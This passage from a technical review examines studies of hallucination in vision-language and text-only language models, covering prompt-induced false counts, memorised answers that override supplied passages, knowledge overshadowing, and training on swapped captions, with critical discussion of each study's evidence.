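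Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tested whether response length itself causes hallucinations. They first asked three vision-language models to describe 500 COCO images. In separate repeats of the task, they either cropped each image to a central square of about a third of its area, or added two sentences describing the image to the prompt and asked for further details. Each change made hallucinations appear earlier in the response.

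Cropping removes objects without adding text, so the build-up of text can't explain that result. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model runs out of objects it can recognise but continues the description, adding things that would fit the scene. This gives some support to the idea that late objects are harder, though the prior may still influence which wrong object the model adds.

They also gave each image five different prompts. On average, about 30 per cent of the hallucinated objects appeared in only one of the five responses, and the rest appeared in more than one. If the exact wording before an error were the main cause, different prompts should have produced more varied errors. The repetition suggests that many of these errors depend on the scene.

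### Copying a false count from the prompt

A model's expectation can also come from the user's words. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) gave three models prompts that overstated the number of objects, such as "Describe the four waterlilies in the image" for a picture of three. They used only images in which the model had counted the objects correctly when asked directly, so an inability to count can't explain the errors.

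When a picture had two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number, but they followed the prompt in roughly 20 to 40 per cent of cases. With more than four objects, they followed it as often as 80 to 90 per cent of the time. One model described 59 cats in a picture of nine. The models had also been less sure of the true count in pictures with more objects. Text therefore had the most influence where the visual evidence was weakest, as in Vankadaru and DuTell's tests with blurred images.

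The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible in each model. An attention head is a small component that carries information from some positions in the input to others, and a model of this size has hundreds. They disabled heads one at a time by replacing each head's output with an average, and ranked them by how often the model switched from the false count to the true one. They then disabled the top three heads in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in the other two models. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

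| Model | False count, intact model | False count, random heads disabled | False count, top heads disabled | True count, intact → top heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 45.7% → 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% | 37.7% → 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% | 30.5% → 70.9% |

Accuracy on direct counting questions stayed about the same or rose slightly. The same heads also affect answers about colour. When a prompt gave an object the wrong colour, disabling them cut errors from 99 to 5 per cent in LLaVA-OneVision and from 85 to 45 per cent in Janus-Pro.

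This is stronger causal evidence than the divergence measurements, because the researchers changed the suspected mechanism while keeping the image and the prompt the same. The copying was probably present in the language model before it was connected to an image encoder. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision share a language model but have different image encoders, and they had the same two most influential heads and shared half of the top ten.

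But the mechanism seems to have little to do with ordinary object hallucination. Disabling the heads changed accuracy on POPE by at most one point. The misleading expectation came from the user's sentence rather than from co-occurrence in training data.

### Visual information that doesn't reach the answer

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used Vo and colleagues' pictures of animals with extra legs to follow the right answer through a model. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read a number from one to nine out of each layer of the language model. They then looked at cases where the full model had answered a question about an altered picture with the familiar number. At some middle layer, the probe gave the true number a probability above 50 per cent in 49.8 per cent of these cases for the 3-billion-parameter version of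 Qwen2.5-VL, and in 62.5 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter version. In later layers, the familiar number became more likely.

In about half or more of these errors, a probe could recover the correct count from inside the model. The model may have been unable to use that count, because a probe is trained for this one task and can detect patterns that later layers do not.

Zhou and colleagues therefore tested how information from the image affects the output. They ran the smaller model on a normal picture and, at one layer, replaced its internal values at the end of the prompt with those from a run on the altered picture. Replacements in the first half of the model's 36 layers had almost no effect. The effect jumped at layer 27, almost entirely because of that layer's attention step.

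Even a replacement at the final layer raised the log odds of the true number over the familiar one by only 0.30 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 1.35. This explains why the model rarely changed its answer. It answered 138 normal pictures correctly, and for 131 of them it gave the same number when shown the altered version. But replacements at early layers may look weaker than they are, because the normal picture remains in the rest of the model and later layers can read the familiar number from it again.

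Training on pairs of normal and altered pictures raised the smaller model's accuracy from 11.6 to 65.2 per cent. Copying only the retrained middle layers into the original model raised accuracy to 24.3 per cent, so the later layers seem to matter for the rest of the gain. The training pictures came from the same benchmark as the test pictures, so the improvement may not extend to new subjects.

The researchers also blurred the images of twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects were unrecognisable. Depending on the model, between 29 and 48 per cent of answers stayed the same at every step. On a corrected version of POPE, overall accuracy fell from 92.7 to 56.8 per cent. That is almost the level of guessing, which accuracy also approached when Lan and colleagues removed POPE's images. Accuracy among the unchanged answers was 93.3 per cent, which is not very surprising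 because these answers were the same as for the clear images, where overall accuracy was 92.7 per cent.

*When Words Speak Louder than Images* examines whether a model can extract the relevant facts and still write the wrong word. In one picture, women play football on a beach while men play volleyball. The model must complete the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach", where the text alone suggests "volleyball". The researchers also asked yes-or-no questions about whether the right activity was in the picture, who was doing it, and whether the wrong pairing of people and activity was true.

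They compared cases where a model kept its wrong text-based guess with cases where the image led it to correct the guess. Accuracy on the first two kinds of question differed by about 10 percentage points on average across four models. On the third kind, such as "Are the women playing volleyball?", the gap was 34 points. But answering "yes" to that question is nearly the same mistake as writing "volleyball" in the caption, so the larger gap partly measures the same error again rather than its cause.

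The cases where a model answered every yes-or-no question correctly are more useful. Five models completed 90 to 96 per cent of these captions correctly even when the text almost completely favoured the wrong word over the right one, and 93 to 98 per cent when the priors were weaker. Every model did worse with strong priors, which suggests that they do some harm at this last step. But strong priors rarely overrode visual facts that the model could state when asked.

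This looks much less serious than the results for extra legs, perhaps partly because the two results rest on different standards of evidence. A model that answers several questions correctly has more usable information than one from which a probe can recover a number. The extra legs are also a small detail in a picture that otherwise strongly supports the familiar answer.

### Guessing from text or inventing an image

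When a model describes an image that isn't there, as in Asadi and colleagues' tests, it may be guessing from the question alone. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose in *Mirage Probes* that the model may instead construct false visual content internally and answer as if it had received a real picture. They argue that removing patterns in the text that give away the answer would help only with guessing.

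Researchers tested two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, with and without the image. If a model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled its answer with the image a "mirage". If the model responded that the image was missing, they labelled its answer with the image a non-mirage. This rule is rough because a model can use an image properly and still reach the answer it would have guessed without it.

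Researchers reworded each question several ways and looked for cases where one version led to a mirage and another did not. Simple probes trained on these pairs used the main stream of information between the model's layers to identify mirages, and were right 57 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the responses did worse, so the probes were detecting more than vocabulary.

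Probes that compared a model's internal activity with and without the image did much better, reaching 97 per cent on one benchmark. But the labels depended on whether the model had objected to a missing image, so these probes may have partly detected the objection.

The evidence for two kinds of mirage comes from differences between benchmarks. For each one, the researchers measured how much the question's text raised the probability of the correct answer:

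text advantage = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was +1.20 on the academic benchmark MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans. On VQA-RAD, the question therefore made the correct answer less likely than a meaningless prompt did. The simple probes were also usually most accurate on VQA-RAD. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that the scan questions lead to false internal images, while the other benchmarks produce a mix of both kinds.

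This is weak evidence that the model invents an image. VQA-RAD includes yes-or-no questions, and a model can be biased toward answering "no", which would often produce wrong answers without any invented image. If the other benchmarks were harder for probes because they mix two mechanisms, separating the questions that seem to need the image from those that don't should have helped the probes, but it did not. The researchers present the distinction between the mechanisms as a hypothesis and leave causal tests to future work.

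Even if the distinction is right, it limits the effect of only some changes to training data. Deleting questions whose answers a model can guess from the text would not stop it from associating a chest X-ray with pneumonia if the two often appeared together in training. Changing the images paired with those words might stop it, because the association would no longer predict the right answer.

### Removing directions found with altered images

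Dastmalchi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals*, used altered images to look for a visual source of hallucination. They took 5,000 captioned COCO photographs and had GPT-3.5 add plausible but absent objects to each caption. An image generator then partly rebuilt each photograph to match the false caption, for instance by adding a bunch of grapes. They made five altered versions of each photograph, for a total of 25,000 images.

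Their method, CIPHER, does not train the model on these images. It runs the model on the original photograph and on the altered versions, with the true caption each time, and records how the numbers inside the language model differ. It then finds the main directions in which they differ. When the model later describes a new image, a program removes the part of its internal state, h, that lies along those directions, v₁ to vᵣ:

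corrected state = h − (h · v₁)v₁ − … − (h · vᵣ)vᵣ

For LLaVA-1.5, the researchers used eight directions and corrected the upper half of the layers.

| Source of the directions | LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs |
|---|---|
| No correction | 20.40 |
| False captions with original images | 15.20 |
| Altered images with true captions | 13.05 |
| Altered images with false captions | 15.71 |

These figures are far below the 50.0 reported earlier because the captions could be no longer than 64 tokens (words or parts of words). BLEU, a measure of similarity to human captions, hardly changed, and CIPHER was as fast as ordinary captioning. Visual contrastive decoding again made little difference, with a CHAIRs score of 20.30.

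Dastmalchi and colleagues conclude that altered images reveal a visual source of hallucination that false captions do not. Altered images worked better, but false captions alone achieved 5.20 of the 7.35 points of improvement, so the two sets of directions may largely correct the same errors. The correction also takes place inside the language model and leaves the encoder unchanged.

Rebuilding a photograph changes its textures and small details as well as its objects, so some of the directions may reflect artifacts of the image generator rather than false objects. Rebuilding the photographs from their true captions and removing the directions found that way would show how much of the improvement depends on the false objects.

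## Memorised associations in text-only generation

Language models that receive only text make a similar error. If a passage states that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, a model asked whom the country fought in the First World War may still answer "Germany". The passage takes the place of the image, and the language prior favours "Germany". Using text largely rules out misperception, the main rival explanation, because a model is unlikely to misread "Taiwan" the way an image encoder might mistake a clock for a surfboard.

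When a question comes with no source text, a wrong answer can't be the result of ignoring a source, because the model has only its memory to rely on. This matters for data augmentation, since training can teach a model to use a passage but cannot easily supply facts it never learned.

### Replacing a name in the passage

The Taiwan example comes from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), in which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues created such conflicts automatically. Their program takes a question, its answer and a passage that contains the answer, and keeps only questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place. It then replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type from the same dataset. The question stays the same but the correct answer changes, so the result is a counterfactual example.

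The replacements were imperfect. The researchers judged 84 per cent of a sample of altered passages fluent, compared with 98 per cent of the originals. They identified the intended answer 82 per cent of the time in altered passages, compared with 91 per cent in the originals.

They trained T5, a language model that writes its answers, on a dataset called Natural Questions. To measure its reliance on memory, they considered only questions that it answered correctly with the original passage, and counted its answers after the replacement:

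memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + replacement answers)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly with the original passages. With the altered passages, it gives the original answer 20 times, the replacement 50 times and something else 30 times. The ratio is 20 ÷ (20 + 50), or about 29 per cent. A model that gave 2 original answers, 5 replacements and 93 others would have the same ratio, although it would be far worse at reading. The ratio therefore needs to be considered alongside the number of other answers.

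T5 rarely gave the replacement answer in more than half of cases. It gave the original answer in up to 20 per cent of cases after training on Natural Questions, and in up to 75 per cent after training on NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories. Many of the remaining answers came from neither memory nor the passage. For example, when an altered passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", the model answered "the oiled bird".

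Some of this instability came from the editing itself. Replacing "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter" creates no conflict, since both names refer to the same person, but after such replacements the model still gave an answer that was neither the original nor the replacement at least 15 per cent of the time. Keeping the original answer can also be sensible when the replacement makes no sense. When the program replaced a date or number with a name, for example giving "Mary Quant" as the date a war began, the model kept the original answer at least 83 per cent of the time on familiar questions.

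### What makes a model prefer its memory

During training, a search program supplied one passage for each question, but the passage did not always contain the answer. The less often it did, the more the model later ignored passages that contradicted its memory, and the effect was large. As with images, the model learns to rely less on a source that often doesn't help.

Training on passages that contain the answer can fail to teach a model to read them if it already knows the answer. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) argues that many such examples strengthen memory, because the model can predict the answer without the passage. This may help explain a result in *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025), where models' use of supplied text rose and then fell as they were trained to follow instructions.

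Larger models also seem to rely more on memory. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the memorisation ratio rose from below 15 per cent for a T5 model with 60 million parameters to at least 50 per cent for one with 11 billion. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found the same tendency across 31 models, including the Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families. They told each model something false, such as that London is the capital of Poland, then asked for the capital. On average, the models gave the remembered capital in 30 per cent of cases.

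Part of this trend arises because smaller models have memorised fewer facts, and a model can't rely on a fact it hasn't memorised. The correlation between size and reliance on memory was about 0.8 for facts such as who wrote a book, which many small models could not recall even without a conflict. It was only 0.43 to 0.48 for official languages and capitals, which all but the smallest models could usually recall.

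How the researchers presented the conflict mattered at least as much. In Qwen3-14B, asking a plain question instead of having the model complete "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the share of remembered answers by 95 percentage points. Replacing the one false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to follow the text, by a median of 19 points. One-sentence tests may therefore overstate how often a model will ignore a full document.

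The conflict may also do little harm when a model is asked to rewrite information. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), models wrote text from true and false data about Czech and Slovak topics. Kimi K3, an AI judge chosen for its agreement with human ratings, scored the texts from false data only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. A second AI judge found a difference three to four times as large, or at most about 0.2 points. But the researchers chose local facts because models were less likely to have memorised them, so the priors were probably weak too.

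### Familiar puzzles with a changed premise

The supplied text can also be a premise in the question. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions with different solutions. The models solved the originals almost perfectly but did worse than people on the altered versions, often repeating the memorised solution. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models answered 84.9 per cent of genuine riddles correctly, but only 50.7 per cent of similar-looking questions with literal answers.

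The second result has two possible explanations. A model may recall the answer to a particular riddle, or it may have learned that anything worded like a riddle needs a clever answer. Memory probably helped with the genuine riddles, since the models could reproduce up to 43 per cent of them nearly word for word after seeing the beginning. Memory explains less about the models' answers to the literal questions, which were probably not in the training data.

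*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes a control for this problem. The researchers changed famous puzzles to make their answers obvious, then rewrote the changed puzzles with a new setting and wording but the same logic. If a model fails a changed puzzle but solves the rewritten version, the familiar wording must have misled it, since both require the same reasoning.

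A premise can also require a model to override one memorised fact while using another. To say which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy, a model must use the new location of Paris but still recall that the tower is in Paris. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested this skill with yes-or-no questions about causes. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were at least 90 per cent accurate when the premise agreed with common knowledge, but close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing when the premise contradicted it.

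Some of those failures may reflect unclear questions. In one example, the premise is that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and the question is whether heavy rain promotes cactus growth. The intended answer is "yes", but the standard prompt also invited the model to "extrapolate beyond the given context". A model that used knowledge of how real cacti respond to heavy rain could reasonably answer "no".

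### Common associations displace rarer ones

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li et al., 2024) introduced the term "knowledge overshadowing" for cases where one part of a prompt suppresses another. For example, when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered "Kim Jong Un". "North Korea" was much more strongly associated with him than "singer" was with anyone else.

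Researchers from the same group measured the effect in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Their training data contained pairs of groups of statements that shared most of their wording but had different answers. In one set, five questions about where an event took place had the answer "Dubai", and a sixth had the answer "Istanbul". After training, they measured how often the model gave the common answer to the rarer question:

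relative hallucination rate = (rate of the common answer on rarer statements) ÷ (rate of the common answer on common statements)

If a model answers "Dubai" to 90 per cent of the Dubai questions and 45 per cent of the Istanbul questions, the rate is 45/90, or 0.5. Dividing by the first figure adjusts for how well the model has learned the common answer.

They varied three quantities:

- **Popularity (P):** the number of common statements divided by the number of rarer ones, from 2 to 100.
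- **Length (L):** the number of tokens in the whole prompt divided by the number in the part that distinguishes the rarer statement. In the North Korea example, "singer" is one token of seven, so L is 7.
- **Model size (S):** the number of parameters.

To keep other influences out, they trained models on sequences of randomly chosen tokens. The hallucination rate rose with the logarithm of each quantity. For popularity, the formula is:

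rate = α × log(P ÷ P₀)

Here α and P₀ are constants fitted to the results. Increasing P from 2 to 10 therefore raises the rate by the same amount as increasing it from 10 to 50. The formula can hold only over a limited range, because a logarithm keeps growing and the rate does not. Length and model size have formulas of the same form with their own constants.

If the formula also holds for ordinary data, the first few rare examples should help most. With 100 common statements and one rare one, adding nine rare statements reduces P from 100 to 10. Adding another 40 reduces P only from 10 to 2, which lowers the rate by less.

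Zhang and colleagues used the formulas to predict how often existing models would hallucinate after further training on English sentences. The average relative error was 8.0 per cent, equivalent to predicting a rate of 54 per cent when the true rate was 50. But they had built the sentences from invented facts with the same controlled ratios, so the test doesn't show that the formulas can predict errors from training on ordinary web text.

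The paper's evidence from ordinary text is much less systematic. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo, a model whose training data is public, gave a list that included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. By the paper's count, the training data contained 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. The paper reports only a handful of such prompts, and a correlation in a few chosen cases can't establish how often popularity causes errors.

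Overshadowing can occur both when a model must recall facts and when the prompt supplies them. The request for female scientists supplied no facts, so the model had to recall suitable names. Another prompt stated that the cat in Schrödinger's box was already dead. When the question was short, GPT-4o correctly gave the cat no chance of being alive. When a longer description of the apparatus surrounded the word "dead", it answered 50 per cent, as in the familiar thought experiment. The answer was in the prompt, much as the photograph is in a captioning model's input.

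The CoDA method tries to restore the influence of the overlooked words. It hides parts of the prompt one at a time to find the part with too little influence on the output, then subtracts the prediction made without that part, as in visual contrastive decoding. On questions about passages with replaced names, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 8.5 to 26.8 per cent.

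### Recalling a fact without a source

In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2023), Kang and Choi studied questions that come with no passage. They proposed that a model often chooses the word that appears most frequently with the subject in its training data. On this account, a model might say that the capital of Canada is Toronto because "Canada" appears more often with "Toronto" than with "Ottawa".

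Models were worse at recalling facts whose two parts rarely appeared together, and neither larger models nor further training removed the difference. However, models also have few chances to learn such facts, so low scores could reflect missing knowledge rather than a bias towards a more common word. Checking whether the wrong answers were the words that most often appear with the subject would help distinguish these explanations.

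Kang and Choi also removed training examples whose subject and answer often appeared together. The model then memorised more of the rare facts left in the training set, but it did not get better at recalling rare facts absent from it. Filtering can weaken a preference for common pairs, but it can't supply a missing fact, such as that Canada's capital is Ottawa. A photograph or passage supplies the missing information if the model uses it.

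### Training on altered passages

Longpre and colleagues tested whether training on altered passages could make T5 answer from the text it is given. They kept the original Natural Questions training data and, for every retrieved passage that contained a suitable answer, added a copy with that answer replaced by another name. This made the training set a quarter larger. Biten and colleagues used a similar idea when they swapped objects in captions, but in Longpre and colleagues' data the new answer is always present in the text that the model receives.

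| Test questions | Memorisation ratio, before → after | Accuracy with original passages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, used in training | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9% → 64.9% |
| Natural Questions, new question but familiar answer | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7% → 64.2% |
| Natural Questions, new question and new answer | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9% → 40.0% |
| NewsQA | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4% → 25.8% |

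The model almost stopped giving memorised answers. Its accuracy fell by 6 points on the training questions, where memory had been useful, but rose slightly on new in-domain questions with familiar answers. It rose by 7.1 points on in-domain questions with new answers and by 4.4 points on NewsQA. The researchers count both of these last two test sets as out-of-distribution, but only NewsQA comes from a different dataset.

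The earlier surfboard calculation predicted a loss on in-domain tests, but there was none on the new Natural Questions items. One reason is that every test passage contained the correct answer in plain words, so relying on the passage was nearly always right. In ordinary use, a search program sometimes returns an irrelevant or false passage, and a model that has learned to rely on its source could then do worse.

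It is also unclear how much of the gain came from replacing the names. All the added passages contained the answer, whereas many of the original training passages did not. If 40 out of every 100 original passages contained it, adding 25 altered ones would raise the share to 52 per cent. The same study had already found that more useful passages reduce memorisation, so this change alone might have helped. Adding unaltered copies of the same passages instead would provide the missing comparison.

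Researchers can now produce such data in much larger amounts. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, released 99,094 examples with replaced names. Their automatic checks confirm that the new name is present and the old one is gone, but not that the passage makes sense. One passage describes a man born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and later mentions the Amritsar White Sox. A model trained on many passages like this might learn to pick out the name that doesn't fit instead of reading for the answer. Ju, Wang and Zhang have not yet trained a model on the dataset, so nobody knows whether this happens.

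Yamin and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind in small models trained on an artificial set of facts. They then trained the models on questions with altered premises, a third of which were irrelevant to the question. The models quickly learned to repeat the name in the premise but never became good at ignoring irrelevant premises. The models easily learned a new answer format that involved no conflict, so the extra training had not simply erased what they knew.

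When the researchers mixed the altered premises into training from the beginning, accuracy approached 100 per cent even on the hardest type of question. The timing of the altered data may therefore matter as much as its content. The researchers could only train GPT-4o further after its original training, and 160 examples with explanations barely improved its accuracy on premises that contradicted its knowledge.

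Training can also encourage a model to read the passage without using altered passages. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on ordinary passages and rewarded it both for correct answers and for answers that the passage supported. This model did better on a separate test with counterfactual passages than a version rewarded only for correct answers, although neither had trained on such passages.

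## Swapping objects in training captions

When Longpre and colleagues replaced a name in a training passage, the model could read the new answer there. Captions are harder to alter, because changing "surfboard" to "clock" in the text leaves a surfboard in the photograph. Biten and colleagues addressed this by adding a list of object names to the model's input and making the same swap in that list.

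Their 2021 study is the most direct test of whether evening out co-occurrence reduces object hallucination in captions. Far fewer captions named an absent object, but most of the improvement came from the list. The altered captions added little and seem to have taught the models to rely on the list more than on the rest of the visual input.

### A list of objects as an extra input

The study used two captioning models trained on COCO. UpDown is the version of TopDown that receives features for proposed object regions, and AoA is a transformer with an additional attention step. For both, an object detector first finds regions of the photograph that probably contain objects and turns each into a vector. The model's attention mechanism then weights these vectors.

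Biten and colleagues added the objects' names to this set. They turned each label, such as "clock", into a vector with FastText, a program that represents words as lists of numbers. The model then received:

v₁, …, vₙ, l₁, …, lᵢ

Here v₁ to vₙ are the region features and l₁ to lᵢ are the labels. The attention mechanism covers both, so the model can choose a word based on how a region looks or on a label. During training, the labels came from COCO's human annotations, but during testing they came from a second object detector, which makes mistakes.

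The paper describes the method as needing no new training data or larger model. That is true of the captioning model, but the second detector gives it visual information that the original version lacked. The detector's labels can therefore reduce hallucination by improving the visual evidence, even if the language prior stays the same.

### From a man to a toothbrush

A program makes each altered example in three steps:

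1. It removes the adjectives attached to any of COCO's 80 kinds of object. "A small black cat is sitting on top of an old table" becomes "A cat is sitting on top of a table", because "small" and "black" might not suit whatever replaces the cat.
2. It replaces one object in the caption with another of the 80 kinds. The choice can depend on how often the new object appears with another object in the caption.
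3. It makes the same replacement in the list of labels.

In Biten and colleagues' example, "A man is holding a bat" becomes "A toothbrush is holding a bat". The original list contains "bat" and three instances of "person", and the program changes one "person" to "toothbrush". The region features still come from a photograph of a man with a bat.

The model therefore lowers its loss by writing "toothbrush" when only a label supports that word. In a true counterfactual example, the photograph would change too. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (Le, Lal and Howard, 2023) later generated counterfactual pairs by replacing a noun in a COCO caption and creating images for both versions.

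Biten and colleagues first trained the models on ordinary captions and introduced the altered ones in a further round of training. They did this to save time and to see whether the new data could undo biases the models had already learned. During this further training, each time a model trained on a caption, it had an equal chance of getting the original or an altered version.

### Three rules for choosing the replacement

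The study compared three ways of choosing the new object:

- **Uniform:** every kind of object has the same chance, 1 in 80.
- **Inverse:** the less often an object appears with the one that stays in the caption, the more likely the program is to choose it.
- **Inverse with updating:** the program uses the inverse rule, but changes its co-occurrence counts after every swap.

Suppose that "person" stays in the caption and that only three other objects exist. "Person" appears 80 times with "surfboard", 15 times with "frisbee" and 5 times with "clock". The inverse rule gives each object a weight of 1 divided by its share of these pairings:

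| Object | Count with "person" | Share | Weight (1 ÷ share) | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surfboard | 80 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 4% |
| Frisbee | 15 | 0.15 | 6.67 | 24% |
| Clock | 5 | 0.05 | 20.00 | 72% |

The last column divides each weight by their total, 27.92. The paper's formula omits this step, which is needed to turn the weights into probabilities. The formula is also undefined for two objects that never appear together, and the paper does not explain how the program handles that case.

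If the program replaces "surfboard" with "clock", the updating rule lowers the count for "surfboard" to 79 and raises the count for "clock" to 6. The chances for the next swap then become 5 per cent for "surfboard", 27 per cent for "frisbee" and 68 per cent for "clock". The updating is meant to stop the program from creating a new bias towards pairs that used to be rare.

The coin flip limits how far any rule can change the data, because about half the captions stay as people wrote them. If the program always replaces the object that accompanies "person", the pairings in the example would be:

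| Captions | Surfboard | Frisbee | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Half altered, uniform rule | 57% | 24% | 19% |
| Half altered, inverse rule | 42% | 19% | 38% |

The ratio of surfboards to clocks falls from 16:1 to about 3:1 under the uniform rule, and to almost 1:1 under the inverse rule. But the inverse rule also makes clocks twice as common as frisbees, which is the kind of new bias that the updating should prevent.

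Biten and colleagues expected updating to equalize the counts faster, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the counts will stay equal. Most of the objects the program removes are surfboards, so their count could keep falling after all three were equal, unless the program resets the table. The paper does not report how even the pairings became under each rule.

### How much the swaps added to the labels

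The table shows CHAIRs, the percentage of captions that name at least one absent object, on COCO's 5,000 test photographs. The last two columns give the results after self-critical training, which rewards captions for a high CIDEr score.

| Version | UpDown | AoA | UpDown, self-critical | AoA, self-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 10.1 | 9.1 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| Labels only | 6.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
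| Labels and uniform swaps | 6.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| Labels and inverse swaps | 6.2 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Labels and inverse swaps with updating | 5.9 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

Before self-critical training, the labels alone lowered UpDown's rate by 3.7 points and AoA's by 2.0. The best swapping rule lowered them by another 0.5 and 0.9 points, respectively. The labels account for 88 per cent of the total improvement in UpDown and 69 per cent in AoA. After self-critical training, the best rule added only 0.1 points to the improvement in UpDown and 0.8 in AoA.

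Biten and colleagues argue that the later points are harder to gain, because some of the remaining errors come from faulty visual features that changing the captions cannot correct. This is a fair reason not to dismiss a half-point gain for being small.

But the smallest gains could easily be due to chance. A difference of 0.1 points is 5 captions out of 5,000, and 0.5 points is 25. If two versions made their errors independently, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.5 points. It is probably smaller because both versions describe the same photographs. However, training the same model twice can also produce different results, and the paper gives only one score for each version. The evidence is better for AoA, where all three rules reduced hallucination both before and after self-critical training.

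Training on the swapped captions also added an extra round of training. The paper doesn't report how a labels-only model performs after the same extra round on the original captions, so some of the 0.5 and 0.9 points may have come from the extra training rather than the swaps.

The labels help much more, although part of the gain may reflect a weak baseline. For UpDown without labels, Biten and colleagues got a CHAIRs of 10.1 without beam search, whereas Rohrbach and colleagues had reported 8.3 with it.

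### The effect of removing adjectives

In a separate comparison, Biten and colleagues trained UpDown on swapped captions with and without removing adjectives. For reference, the labels-only version scored 6.4.

| Swapping rule | CHAIRs, adjectives kept | CHAIRs, adjectives removed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Inverse | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Inverse with updating | 6.5 | 5.9 |

Swapping objects made almost no difference when the adjectives stayed, and the updating rule did slightly worse than no swapping. The updating rule gained 0.5 points only when the program also removed adjectives.

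The researchers suggest that updating creates more false associations with adjectives because it produces a greater variety of pairs. A model might train on "cute little broccoli" and then on "cute little clock", and learn to connect these phrases. Alternatively, plainer captions may reduce hallucination by themselves, since the model has fewer words from which to guess the next object. The researchers did not test captions with the adjectives removed and the objects unchanged, which would help to separate these explanations.

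### Looking at the image or trusting the list

To find out what UpDown had learned from the swaps, Biten and colleagues removed one of its two inputs during testing by setting that input's values to zero. The table again shows CHAIRs.

| Training | Both inputs | Region features only | Detector's labels only | Human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 6.4 | 9.2 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Uniform swaps | 6.3 | 9.4 | 26.1 | 24.7 |
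| Inverse swaps | 6.2 | 9.2 | 29.2 | 28.0 |
| Inverse swaps with updating | 5.9 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 17.1 |

Without the region features, the model had only a list of objects to write from. In this setting, the version trained without swaps named an absent object in more than a third of its captions. Replacing the detector's labels with correct human ones lowered that rate by only 0.1 points, so this version made little use of the list. The version trained with updating hallucinated much less, and correct labels lowered its rate by another 3.1 points.

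Without the labels, the version trained with updating instead did slightly worse than the one trained without swaps. Biten and colleagues conclude that their method makes a model rely more on the labels and less on visual features. They present this as an advantage, partly because they consider the region features unreliable.

A weaker language prior could also explain the improvement when the model had only labels. A model that associates people on beaches less strongly with surfboards should be less likely to mention a surfboard that isn't among the labels. But a weaker prior should also have helped when the model had only region features, and there the rate rose from 9.2 to 9.8. The two results fit greater reliance on the labels better than a weaker prior. The evidence is limited, since 0.6 points is about 30 captions and the models had always trained with both inputs.

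The training data would also encourage trust in the label. In the toothbrush example, the region features and the label conflict, and the label is always right. A more direct test would give the model a photograph of a cat with the label "dog" and record which word it writes, with and without training on swaps.

A captioning model that relies on the detector still uses the image indirectly, because the detector gets its labels from the photograph. Relying on the detector is sensible if it identifies objects more reliably than the captioning model does. But the captioning model will repeat the detector's mistakes, and training will not push it to get better at using the image directly.

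### Perfect labels

Biten and colleagues then gave the models both inputs but replaced the detector's labels with COCO's human ones. Before self-critical training, the best swapping rule lowered UpDown's CHAIRs from 4.5 to 3.6 and AoA's from 4.4 to 2.7, nearly twice the reductions with the detector's labels. After self-critical training, AoA still improved from 4.3 to 3.7, but UpDown stayed at 3.5 under the best rule and got slightly worse under the other two.

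The researchers take this as a sign that their method will work better as detectors improve. Updating gave the best results, which they consider confirmation that uniform co-occurrence reduces hallucination.

However, this test strongly favours a model that relies on its list. CHAIR treats every object in COCO's human labels as present, so a program that named only the objects on the list would score a perfect 0 without using the photograph. Greater reliance on the labels would produce the larger gains whether or not the language prior had changed.

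### Photographs with unusual pairs

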